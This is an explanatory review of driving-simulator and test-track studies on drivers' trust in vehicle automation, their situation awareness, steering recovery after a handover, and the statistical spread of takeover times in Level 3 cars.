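Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Facial Expressions*, used two trust questionnaires and a camera pointed at the participant's face. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 65 and analysed data from the 19 who completed every part. Each participant drove the leader-follower course five times in a moving simulator, at about 12 minutes per drive. One drive was entirely manual. In the other four, the automation controlled either speed alone or both speed and steering, and was either reliable or unreliable. Participants decided when to use it.

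On both questionnaires, average trust rose above its starting level after drives with reliable automation and fell after drives with unreliable automation.

Neubauer and colleagues then used a statistical method to sort the participants into groups by age, personality, attitude to uncertainty, and initial trust, stress and workload. They compared different numbers of groups and found that four gave the best balance between fitting the data and keeping the model simple.

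| Group | People | Main traits | Researchers' view of their trust | Driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Oldest, outgoing, keen on change | Too high | More frequent |
| 2 | 6 | Anxious when uncertain | Too low | Less frequent |
| 3 | 3 | Agreeable, less conscientious | Best calibrated | Less frequent |
| 4 | 4 | Youngest, preferred predictability | Biased against automation from the start | More frequent |

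A violation meant hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle, or spending more than three seconds outside the allowed lane position or following distance.

Three of the groups fit the idea that badly calibrated trust leads to bad driving. Groups 1 and 4 had opposite attitudes to the automation and both made frequent errors, while the well-calibrated Group 3 made fewer. Group 2 is the exception because its members supposedly trusted the automation too little and still drove well.

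This is weak support, partly because each group had only three to six members. More seriously, Neubauer and colleagues used the violations to help decide whose trust was well calibrated. They cited Group 3's low violation rate as evidence of good calibration, so it cannot also confirm that good calibration improves driving. They treated Group 2's low rate as a sign of too little trust, because its members reacted anxiously despite making few errors. But those members may have shown good judgement, since their trust fell most sharply when the automation was unreliable and controlled both speed and steering.

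The facial expressions are also open to interpretation. Members of Group 1 showed more anger and fear when they drove than when the automation did, which Neubauer and colleagues took as a sign of excessive trust in the automation. They may simply have found driving by hand more stressful. Across all participants, expressions did not consistently match driving performance. Neubauer nevertheless argues, in Route Fifty's *How's my driving?*, that reading faces could help researchers follow trust continuously instead of asking people about it afterwards. (The article calls the participants soldiers, but the laboratory's report does not.)

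To test whether trust explains the two errors, researchers would need to compare each person's trust in the automation with when that person used it, and with whether the person or the automation would have driven better at those moments. Neubauer and colleagues do not report how long each group left the automation on. The advice system estimated whether the person or the automation was likely to drive each zone better, so researchers could use its estimates for the last part of the comparison.

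### When the vehicle tells the driver what to do

The Army also funded experiments on trust at the University of Michigan. One aim, according to the Automotive Research Center's *ARC Team Explores Drivers' Trust in Automated Cars* (2020), was to let one soldier both drive and carry out surveillance, which now takes two. Dawn Tilbury, who led the research, wanted drivers to have "appropriate trust" instead of blind trust.

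Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, tested whether spoken messages could help. They analysed data from 30 drivers, aged about 26 on average, in a fixed simulator. The car drove itself along a two-lane highway at 70 mph (113 km/h) while the driver searched for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen.

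In each drive of about ten minutes, the car approached four stopped vehicles, two or three of them in its own lane. The automation could not steer around these, so the driver had to take over or the car would brake hard at the last moment.

The scoring made drivers weigh the search task against driving safely. They earned one point for each completed search, but lost 15 if they came within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 for a collision or emergency braking. The highest scorers won cash.

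Everyone drove once with no messages. In another drive, a voice said "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. In a third, the voice said this at 6.5 seconds, then added either "Take control now" or "No action needed" at five seconds.

| Average result | No message | Warning only | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score from questionnaire | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
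| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time from obstacle appearing to driver taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance from obstacle at lane change | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

(These times start when the obstacle appears on the screen, so they are not takeover times in the usual sense.)

Drivers reported more trust and looked at the road less with either the warning alone or the instruction than with no message. Trust scores did not differ reliably between the two messages, although the Automotive Research Center describes trust as highest with the instruction. But with the instruction, drivers took control nearly two seconds later and got about 45 metres closer to the obstacle than with the warning alone.

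The timing of the messages suggests that drivers waited longer because they knew an instruction was coming. This is a simpler explanation than greater trust, which is how Petersen and colleagues interpreted the wait, since a driver might wait for an instruction whatever she thinks of the car's driving. The instruction came about nine seconds after the obstacle appeared, and drivers took control at 9.9 seconds on average, shortly after hearing it. The warning without an instruction also came at about nine seconds, but drivers had typically taken control a second earlier. They seem to have looked for themselves because they knew the voice would not tell them what to do.

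Drivers with the instruction waited so long that, on average, they changed lanes only 9 metres before they would have incurred the 15-point penalty. The voice was always right, so the experiment cannot show whether those drivers would have noticed in time if the voice had wrongly said "No action needed".

The instruction did help in another way. When drivers had the instruction, those who trusted the automation more completed more searches, but trust made little difference to their searching in the other two drives. Trusting the car may help a driver with a second task only if she also knows when she needs to intervene.

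A driver who switches at the right moments can still over-rely on automation by failing to watch it while it drives. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. Such inattention is a mistake at Level 2 even if nothing happens, because the driver is required to monitor the automation, but at Level 3 it matters more whether the driver responds when asked to take over.

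In another Michigan study, Azevedo-Sa (2020) developed a system that detected during the drive when drivers trusted the car too much or too little. It encouraged those who trusted too little and warned those who trusted too much, which shortened the average period of misplaced trust by about 40 per cent. Azevedo-Sa presents better performance and safety as potential benefits, a more cautious claim than saying that drivers made better decisions about when to take over. Driver monitoring faces a similar problem, because a camera can detect where someone is looking more easily than whether they are ready to drive.

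### What the driver's choice does for the rest of the crew

The experiments above compare one person with one machine. In a convoy, the driver's decision also affects the people searching for threats. *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives* (Stevenson, 2025) studied this effect in 40 teams of six people.

Each team used three linked simulators, with a driver and a lookout in each. The lead driver travelled at 45 mph (72 km/h), and the other two each followed 100 feet (30 metres) behind the vehicle in front. All six searched for targets, such as particular vehicles or pedestrians. The lookouts also matched shapes on a tablet throughout the drive, to imitate constant surveillance.

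Every team completed four 16-minute drives in random order. In one they had no assistance, and in another all three vehicles drove themselves. In a third, the lead lookout had a system that detected targets and gave alerts. The fourth combined automated driving with the alerts. When the vehicles drove themselves, the drivers had to stay attentive in case they needed to take back control.

After each drive, participants rated their workload on scales from 0 to 100. Automated driving reduced the drivers' workload but not the lookouts'.

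| Average rating | Drivers, no assistance | Drivers, automated driving | Lookouts, no assistance | Lookouts, automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 52 | 46 | 64 | 64 |
| Physical demand | 28 | 15 | 24 | 25 |
| Effort | 50 | 39 | 60 | 61 |
| Monitoring their own performance | 58 | 39 | 56 | 56 |
| Coordinating with the team | 60 | 45 | 60 | 57 |

The physical demand on drivers fell by about half, but the mental demand fell by only about an eighth. Drivers no longer had to steer, but they still had to search for targets and stay ready to drive.

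The lookouts' workload ratings hardly changed, so they don't support Stevenson's argument that automation may shift more of the burden onto lookouts. The workload gap between drivers and lookouts widened because the drivers' work became easier. The alerts did not noticeably reduce the lookouts' workload, but only one of the three lookouts received them, so the average for all three would understate any benefit to that person.

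More troubling for the Army, the drivers may not have used their spare attention to help look for targets. Their performance-monitoring ratings fell sharply when the vehicles drove themselves, and Stevenson takes this as a sign that they became less involved in the search. But the ratings reflect how participants felt, not how many targets they found. Only three of the 240 participants had served in the military, and a trained crew might share the work differently.

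The experimenters fixed the roles and the use of automation in each drive, so the study did not test anyone's decision to hand over control. But it does point to a factor missing from the Army Research Laboratory's advice system, which compared only how well the human and the automation would drive a stretch. In a crew, it may be worth handing over to a slightly worse automated driver if the human can then find more threats, but only if the human actually takes on some of the lookout's work. Stevenson recommends systems that detect when someone is overloaded and reassign tasks within the team, whereas the shared-control system built by Luo and colleagues responds to the driver's workload by changing how strongly it steers.

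## How drivers regain awareness of the road and control of the steering

A driver who takes over has to find out what is happening around the car and regain her feel for how it responds to the steering wheel. She has finished neither when her hands reach the wheel. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up about half a second after the takeover request and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about 3 seconds to check a mirror. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) cite these averages in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* as background to their own experiment on how much people can learn about the surrounding traffic in a few seconds.

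### Rebuilding a traffic scene from memory

Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips on a monitor. Each clip showed the view from a car travelling at about 100 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with mirrors and either four or six other cars nearby. After 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, the screen went black. Viewers then recreated the final moment on an overhead view of the road by adding cars, sliding them into position and marking each as slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own. Each viewer did this 24 times.

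The researchers split the viewers into two groups. Both groups saw the same 24 scene endings, but their clips started at different points, so one group might see only the last 3 seconds of a scene and the other the last 12. This design ensured that longer clips did not seem to help just because they happened to show easier traffic.

Viewers did better with more time, but some kinds of knowledge stopped improving much sooner than others.

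| What viewers had to reproduce | Viewing time after which they no longer reliably improved |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | Still improving at 20 s |

This order makes sense because a viewer who has spotted a car can easily remember which of the three lanes it was in. To judge its speed, she has to find the car and then watch its position change. The eye-tracking data, usable for 21 of the viewers, fit this explanation. Between about 2 and 4 seconds into a clip, viewers divided their gaze roughly equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. After about 7 seconds, they looked more at the road and glanced at the mirrors less often.

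In the earlier example, a lorry is blocking the driver's lane and her car asks her to take over. If she first steers after 3 seconds, she may know which lanes have cars in them but may not yet know whether the car in her mirror is catching up with her. She needs to know this before she pulls out.

Twenty seconds is not a general figure for judging speed, because the other cars in the clips differed in speed from the viewer's car by at most 9 km/h, and some by only 4.5 km/h. At the smaller difference, the gap between the cars changes by less than 4 metres in 3 seconds, which is hard to see from a distance. A car approaching from behind 40 km/h faster than the viewer's would close about 33 metres in that time, and the viewer would probably notice it sooner. Lu and colleagues did not test differences that large, or cars that braked or changed lanes.

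The other times in the table are also approximate. Viewers may have kept improving by amounts too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from chance. Some scenes were much harder than others, since viewers had more trouble with distant cars and heavier traffic. Lu and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one warning time for every takeover.

Viewers who said they had too little time did not reliably make larger errors than those who were satisfied. In an earlier pilot study, seven people watched similar clips and pressed a key once they would have felt safe taking over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the shortest time was 3 seconds. If feeling ready is such a poor measure of what a person knows, a button for drivers to confirm they are ready may be a weak safeguard.

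### Hazards that are still out of sight

A driver may also need to anticipate a hazard she cannot see, such as a pedestrian who may be about to step out from behind a lorry parked beside a crossing. Researchers call this a latent hazard, and usually count a driver as having anticipated it if she looks towards the place where it could emerge. Anticipating a latent hazard takes comprehension and projection as well as perception.

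Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, varied how much warning drivers had before a latent hazard in a simulator. In one condition, people drove by hand throughout. In four others, the automation drove while they worked on a task inside the car for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. A tone then signaled them to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the hazard appeared.

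Samuel and colleagues found that drivers who had been in control all along detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than drivers returning from automation who had 4 seconds. The returning drivers did as well as the others only when they had at least 8 seconds. The study tested nothing between 6 and 8 seconds, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) also found that a couple of seconds made a large difference. They randomly assigned 50 people to have either 4 or 6 seconds between the takeover request and having to drive. Participants played a game on a tablet while the simulated car drove itself. The trip lasted about 45 minutes and included eight latent hazards, none of which became an emergency. Drivers with 4 seconds looked at 29 per cent of the hazards on average, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47 per cent.

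Even the drivers with more time missed over half of the hazards, though automation may not have caused all of these misses. People also overlook hidden hazards when they drive by hand throughout, and Vlakveld and colleagues had no comparison group that did so. Samuel and colleagues had one, so their experiment is better evidence of what drivers lose by handing over control.

An experiment at the University of Massachusetts Amherst seems to contradict both results. In *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control* (2020), Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues alerted 21 drivers 6 seconds before each hazard. The drivers, whose average age was about 21, each made eight drives in a fixed simulator at about 35 mph (56 km/h). They played solitaire in two drives, read in two, held a mock phone call in two, and had no task in the other two.

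| Task while the automation drove | Average time looking away from the road | Rating of mental demand | Hazards noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solitaire on a tablet | 51.2 s | 54.5 | 95.7% |
| Reading on a tablet | 47.8 s | 65.5 | 95.7% |
| Mock phone call | 16.2 s | 70.9 | 92.0% |
| None | 11.5 s | 29.4 | 91.7% |

Knodler and colleagues conclude that 6 seconds is enough, even for a driver who has been distracted, but their alert included a picture of the coming hazard. A driver who has just seen a picture of a pedestrian crossing knows what to look for and does not have to survey the whole scene. Some of the hazards, including a roundabout and a set of roadworks, were also in plain view. The picture and the visibility of these hazards probably explain much of the gap between this experiment's figures of over 90 per cent and the 47 per cent that Vlakveld and colleagues found at 6 seconds.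 Knodler and colleagues call for a repeat of the experiment without the specific alert.

Their results are also weak evidence about which task is the most distracting, because drivers noticed nearly every hazard, which left hardly any room for a task to make a difference. Each person did each task only twice, so a gap of four percentage points amounts to fewer than two hazards across the whole group. Like Vlakveld and colleagues, they had no drivers who stayed in control throughout, since even the "no task" drivers had handed over to the automation and taken back control.

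Experience also affects how quickly drivers regain awareness. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) compared two groups and reported the result in their title, *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers*. They note that the 8-second figure came from younger drivers. Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the clips, where people who drove more often placed cars and judged their speeds more accurately. The 8-second figure may therefore be too cautious for a middle-aged commuter, but carmakers also have to allow for new drivers.

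### What clips and simulators miss

Watching the clips was easier than a real takeover because viewers had no book or game to put down, knew they would have to reproduce the scene, and did not have to drive at the same time. They also came from an engineering university, and engineering students tend to have better spatial skills than the general population. Lu and colleagues therefore suspect that real drivers need more time than the viewers did.

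Other features made the task harder. Viewers could not turn their heads, and the animation lacked some of the cues for judging distance. The soundtrack was the same motorway noise whatever the traffic did. In a real car, a driver who is reading can hear a lorry alongside and feel her car brake, so she may know something about the traffic before she looks up. Viewers may also have forgotten where some cars were while placing others, so some of the errors may reflect poor memory rather than poor awareness.

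It is also unclear whether steering helps people stay aware of the road. Lu and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who controlled the car remembered dangerous vehicles better than people who only watched, and another in which people spotted hazards more slowly while driving than while watching a video. Steering may draw attention to the cars that matter most and leave less for everything else.

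Besides the usual limits of eye tracking and simulators, the experiments on hidden hazards had some of their own. Samuel and colleagues told drivers to keep their eyes down for more than a minute, which ensured that they lost track of the road. Many people would find that hard to do in a car moving at speed. A driver who glanced up occasionally would know more about the road than these participants did when she began to regain awareness.

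In another respect, the simulators may have made drivers look too alert. Vlakveld and colleagues' participants received a takeover request at each of the eight hazards, about one every six minutes, and must soon have learned to expect them. The owner of a Level 3 car could go for hours without one and become much less prepared. These influences bias the results in opposite directions, so nobody can convert a simulator figure such as 8 seconds into a road figure by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

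### Relearning how far to turn the wheel

A driver can know where every car is and still steer badly. Drivers learn through practice how far the car moves for a given turn of the wheel, but that relationship changes with speed. Sideways acceleration on a given curve rises with the square of the speed, so it is four times as great at 120 km/h as at 60 km/h. A turn of the wheel that moves the car gently across a lane in town would make it swerve violently on a motorway.

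People adapt quickly to changes in how a car responds to steering while they are steering it, because they can see and feel the result of each movement. A driver who hands over control in slow traffic and takes it back at motorway speed has not had that chance to adapt.

Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested the effect in a real car. Twenty-two drivers took part on a test track, according to Kubota's (2016) report for Stanford University. They drove a course that included a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. The researchers could change how the steering behaved before the driver took the wheel again.

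One change was to the steering ratio, which relates the angle of the steering wheel to the angle of the wheels on the road. This imitated a change of speed because the same hand movement now had a larger or smaller effect on the car's path. The other was to the steering torque, the turning force the driver feels at the wheel.

After the change in steering ratio, drivers went through a significant period of adaptation before they steered as they had previously, but they needed no such period after the change in torque. A likely reason is that drivers can adjust to a change in torque by making the same movement with a different force, while a change in ratio requires a different movement.

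The effect also appeared when drivers made six more runs with the original steering settings, according to BGU, the Israeli university where one of the researchers, Ilana Nisky, works. Those who had adapted to the new ratio had to adjust again, and did not turn the wheel far enough to complete the lane change properly. This makes sense if the altered steering was more responsive, because drivers would have learned to make smaller movements and kept making them.

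Telling a driver about the change may not be enough to prevent this. Nisky distinguishes conscious knowledge from the control of movement, which works largely without conscious thought and has to learn the new relationship through experience. A message such as "You are now travelling faster" would therefore not replace a few seconds of steering.

The errors were modest, and IOL's *Retaking control of autonomous cars is tricky* reports that drivers did not leave the course. But the same errors would be more dangerous on a motorway than on a test track, because another car may be in the next lane. In Stanford's 2016 press release, *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior*, the researcher Lene Harbott warns that designers would need to study their own handover method in detail.

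The experiment only imitated a change of speed. When a car actually goes faster, the driver can hear the wind and see the scenery passing more quickly, and may steer more gently as a result. She also has less time and room to correct a mistake.

### Why steady steering can take 40 seconds

Drivers need time to settle even when the steering has not changed. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured this in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. They report results for 37 experienced drivers aged 28 to 67. (They also state that 46 people finished the study and that 12 had missing data, which would leave 34.)

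The automated car followed a motorway with gentle bends at up to 70 mph (113 km/h). In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds or more. In both, the driver then steered and controlled the speed for a minute before the automation came back on. Merat and colleagues compared the first minute of manual driving in each drive, in 5-second steps.

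For about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, the car hardly wandered in its lane and drivers made few steering corrections. Then both the wandering and the corrections increased sharply. Drivers overcorrected for the next 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds.

The calm start does not mean that drivers had already recovered, because the automation had been keeping the car in the centre of its lane, and on such gentle bends the car would have stayed in the lane for a while with little help. Merat and colleagues treat these 10 seconds as a delay before drivers properly resumed control. Measuring only this period would have suggested that people steer best immediately after taking over.

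Drivers' gaze settled sooner when the handoff followed a schedule. After the six-minute switch-off, they looked at the centre of the road fairly steadily. After a switch-off caused by their own inattention, they took 15 to 20 seconds to look back at the road, and their gaze then wandered again until about 40 seconds had passed.

Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the handoff. The gaze data support this, but the steering data are harder to interpret. Drivers made more steering corrections after the scheduled handoff, which the researchers take as a sign of better control, but they treat the burst of corrections after 10 seconds as a sign of difficulty. Measuring how much the car wandered in its lane might have shown which interpretation was right, but this did not differ reliably between the two drives. Drivers also went more slowly after the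 unscheduled handoff, averaging 113 km/h instead of 118, perhaps because they were being careful.

The unscheduled handoff was less predictable than the scheduled one, and it always came when the driver had been looking away, so she was less aware of the road to begin with. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of knowing the handoff's timing from the benefit of having watched the road beforehand.

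Drivers took forty seconds to steer steadily, but they may need less time to steer safely. Merat and colleagues analysed handoffs that did not involve an emergency, and a car can wander slightly without leaving its lane. The researchers also did not compare these minutes with a fully manual drive, so they could not tell whether the steering had returned to normal or had only stopped changing. The same pattern appeared in later minutes of manual driving, so practice did not quickly remove the effect.

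In an experiment summarised by the US Department of Transportation, drivers who had to keep or change lanes in unexpected situations also went more slowly and steered less steadily at Level 3 than at Level 0, where a person does all the driving. At Level 3 they adjusted their posture, apparently to prepare to take over. The measurements were also stable at Level 5, but a fully automated car steers itself, so only the comparison with Level 0 is relevant to how people recover.

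### Hockey players and the limits of a small sample

Some drivers may regain awareness and control more slowly than others because of an old head injury. Researchers at Binghamton University in New York State tested this in a study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They compared 17 ice hockey players who had a history of concussions or other blows to the head with 17 people of about the same age who did not play high-contact sports, according to Thompson (2026), in *Self-Driving Cars Might Not Be Safe For Everyone, Study Says*. Each person spent an hour in a simulated Level 3 car.

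The hockey players completed 81 per cent of their takeovers successfully, compared with 93 per cent for the other group, according to Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026). They were slower to take control and kept it successfully for less time. They also had more trouble with questions after a takeover, such as whether there would soon be more cars on the road. Such questions test projection. Lu and colleagues, who tested projection indirectly through the speeds of other cars, found that it took longest to recover.

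With so few people, the gap between 81 and 93 per cent is weak evidence. One player who failed every takeover would lower his group's success rate by almost 6 percentage points, so two such players could account for the whole difference.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the gap could be. Suppose, as the worst case, that each driver either always succeeded or always failed. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for the difference would then be:

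1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 17 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 17) ≈ 0.22

The measured gap of 12 points would have a margin of error of 22 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 34 points, or the hockey players could be 10 points better. The margin would be narrower if most drivers failed only occasionally. Neither Binghamton University nor Thompson reports the number of takeovers per driver, which a better estimate would require, or whether the difference in success rates was statistically reliable.

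The other results are consistent with this finding, but they come from the same 34 people, so they do not confirm it independently. If the hockey players happened to include two or three unusually poor drivers, those drivers would probably have done badly on every measure. Even a reliable difference would not prove that head injuries caused it, because hockey players may also differ from other people in how much they drive or how well they sleep.

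The players did no worse than the others on tests of mental ability and did not report more mental stress. If the difference in takeovers is real, such tests might not identify drivers who struggle to take over.

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) studied the link between mental abilities and takeovers in a larger sample. Their 118 drivers, aged 20 to 60, took tests of abilities that included working memory and suppressing a response. In a simulator, they then had to take over and change lanes to avoid an obstacle while faster traffic passed around them. This design lets researchers compare each driver's success with their own abilities, instead of inferring the effect of an injury from the average result for a group of athletes.

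## How widely takeover times vary

A comparison of 34 people is too small to establish how much drivers differ from one another. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These yielded 520 average takeover times, since most experiments tested several groups or conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

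The shortest and longest times come from very different tests. In one experiment, drivers only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, a countdown gave drivers a minute to take over, and they took 19.8 seconds. Some of the spread also comes from how experimenters measured takeover time. Zhang and colleagues counted braking, steering or a button press as the end of a takeover. They also included experiments with no takeover request, in which timing started when the hazard appeared.

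### Three ways to compare the experiments

Zhang and colleagues analysed the data with three methods, because each has a weakness that another can offset.

The first method compares two conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. The experimenter keeps everything else the same, so the changed condition probably causes any difference between the two averages. But only 4 to 17 experiments make each comparison.

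The second method correlates the 520 averages with 18 features of the experiments. It uses all the data but can easily mislead. For example, drivers who only had to keep the car steady on a straight road took 3.43 seconds on average, while those who had to decide whether to brake or steer took 2.66. Experimenters tended to set the harder decisions in urgent situations, when drivers act sooner, so the difficulty itself probably didn't make them faster.

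The third method is a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. It also accounts for the tendency of averages from the same experiment to be similar. In the baseline case, a driver at Level 3 is looking at something she isn't holding when she hears a request to take over urgently, and she has no other traffic to consider. The model estimates an average takeover time of 2.15 seconds for this case.

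| Circumstance | Change within the same experiment | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Driver has a visual task but holds nothing | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Driver must allow for other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Request includes a sound | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Driver has taken over once before | −1.00 s | not included |
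| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | not included |
| Driver's eyes were closed | +1.19 s | not included |

The within-experiment figures for traffic, sound, anticipation and closed eyes each come from five experiments or fewer. Zhang and colleagues used a significance test that needs at least six, so none of these four effects could have reached statistical significance, however large it was.

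The model works with the logarithm of takeover time, so each circumstance changes the time by a percentage. Holding a device adds about 26 per cent. That is 0.56 seconds in the urgent baseline case, but about 0.9 seconds in a case with little urgency, where the driver would otherwise take 3.43 seconds.

Holding something probably slows drivers because they have to put it down and move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the request. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of 42 papers, fits this explanation. Tasks that combined looking, thinking and using the hands delayed drivers more than those that involved only looking and thinking. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently,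 and suggest that a mounted screen could be safer.

Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people in more than one condition. Many of the averages therefore include people who had just practised, so 2.72 seconds may be too low for a car owner who rarely takes over.

### What the averages leave out

The 520 takeover times in the review by Liang and colleagues range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues call them "takeover cases", but each is the average of a group. Averaging hides the fastest and slowest people in each group, so individual times may vary more widely than this range shows.

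An experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) shows how much it can hide. In one condition, young drivers with no other task took over in moderately dense traffic. According to Liang and colleagues, their takeover times had a mean of 3.32 seconds and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the mean, of 1.44 seconds. Suppose that researchers repeated this test with many groups of 20 drivers. The group averages would mostly fall within this distance of the mean:

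1.96 × 1.44 / √20 ≈ 0.63 seconds

About 95 per cent of the averages would lie between 2.7 and 4.0 seconds, even though drivers within each group differed by several seconds.

Drivers' takeover times also vary more in conditions where the average is long. Across the 397 conditions for which Zhang and colleagues had both figures, the mean and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The minute-long countdown, an extreme case, had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. A driver one standard deviation slower than average therefore took about 29 seconds, well beyond the longest average in the data set.

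Average takeover times may leave out the slowest drivers. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so experimenters exclude that driver from the mean. If 19 drivers take 3 seconds on average and the twentieth hits the obstacle without reacting, the reported mean is still 3 seconds.

### From an average to the slowest drivers

Körber and colleagues gave drivers a time budget of 7 seconds at 120 km/h. An engineer cannot work out how many drivers would need longer from the mean and standard deviation alone, because that number also depends on the shape of the distribution.

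Researchers usually find that takeover times are right-skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers, because the times have a lower limit but no fixed upper one. If the mean is 3 seconds, a driver can easily take 6 seconds but can't take zero. The bell-shaped normal curve is therefore a poor choice for describing takeover times, since it is symmetrical. A few slow drivers also raise the mean but hardly affect the median, the time by which half the drivers have acted. In the 14 experiments that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12 per cent higher than the median.

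A log-normal curve has this shape. Its logarithms follow a normal curve, so it has no values below zero. The spread of the logarithms, *σ*, comes from the mean and the standard deviation:

*σ*² = ln(1 + 1.44² / 3.32²) ≈ 0.172, so *σ* ≈ 0.415

The median and the 95th percentile, the time by which 95 per cent of drivers have acted, follow from it:

Median = 3.32 / e^(0.172 / 2) ≈ 3.0 seconds

95th percentile = 3.05 × e^(1.645 × 0.415) ≈ 6.0 seconds

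(The second line uses the median before rounding, 3.05.) The two curves have the same mean and standard deviation but differ in the tail.

| | Normal curve | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Half of drivers have acted by | 3.3 s | 3.0 s |
| 95 per cent have acted by | 5.7 s | 6.0 s |
| 99 per cent have acted by | 6.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Drivers who need more than 7 s | 0.5% | 2% |
| Drivers who act before the request | 1% | 0% |

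Under the log-normal curve, the typical driver is slightly faster, but about four times as many drivers run out of time. The driver at the 95th percentile acts with only about a second left, or 32 metres at 120 km/h.

The log-normal curve is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their 520 averages better than a normal curve, but it may not fit individual times within one experiment. A slightly different curve could fit the data equally well around 3 seconds and give a different estimate at 7 seconds.

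The 7-second deadline also affected the data. Drivers could avoid the obstacle only by taking over before they reached it, and those who saw it approaching had good reason to hurry. The experiment therefore could not show how long the slowest drivers would have taken with nothing in their way. For the same reason, the 2 per cent is only an estimate of how many drivers would need more than 7 seconds if the curve continued past the deadline, not a crash rate.

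Such curves also cannot account for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases beyond the 99.999th percentile, or fewer than one takeover in 100,000. Even if all 4,556 participants had taken over successfully once, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,500 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The researchers therefore say their analysis is not suitable for recommending a safe time budget.

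### Taking over without a deadline

More than half of the 520 averages come from urgent situations. A non-urgent handoff, such as one before a motorway exit, should be much more common. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied this kind with 26 drivers in a simulator.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) describes drivers aged 20 to 52 travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h). In one condition they monitored the automation, and in the other they read a newspaper. The car prompted them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, in ordinary motorway traffic with no obstacle ahead and no deadline.

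The drivers' times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest takeover took more than 13 times as long as the fastest, although everyone used the same simulator and nobody faced an emergency. It was also about 6 seconds longer than the longest of the 520 averages. At 113 km/h, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

Eriksson and Stanton found that reading a newspaper made drivers slower to take over and their times more variable. They also reviewed 25 earlier studies, most of them about urgent takeovers. The average takeover time in those studies was 2.96 seconds, and the drivers in their own experiment took substantially longer.

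Like Vlakveld and colleagues' participants, these drivers probably learned to expect the requests, but getting them so often may also have made each one seem unimportant. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton argues that designers must accommodate the full range of response times instead of designing for the mean or median. The researchers also warn against using emergency experiments to decide how much notice drivers need for a routine handoff.

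### Unable to hurry, or in no hurry

A driver who takes 20 seconds to take over may be unable to act sooner or may see no reason to. The psychologist Heikki Summala drew this distinction between ability and motivation in a review of how quickly drivers brake, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to takeovers. They found average takeover times of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Drivers also take longer when their time budget is longer, which suggests that takeover time doesn't depend only on ability. Drivers with time to spare can check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel.

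*Once a driver, always a driver* (de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues, 2024) shows the choice more directly. In a moving simulator, 38 Porsche employees, none older than 40, watched a television comedy while the car drove itself at 130 km/h. They had to take over six times to avoid roadworks, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds to do so. With 20 seconds, some drivers changed lanes almost at once and others carried on towards the roadworks before they moved over. Yet the time they took to start moving the wheel was fairly similar in all the conditions, though somewhat shorter when they had less time to take over, so the drivers who changed lanes late had evidently not been slow to react.

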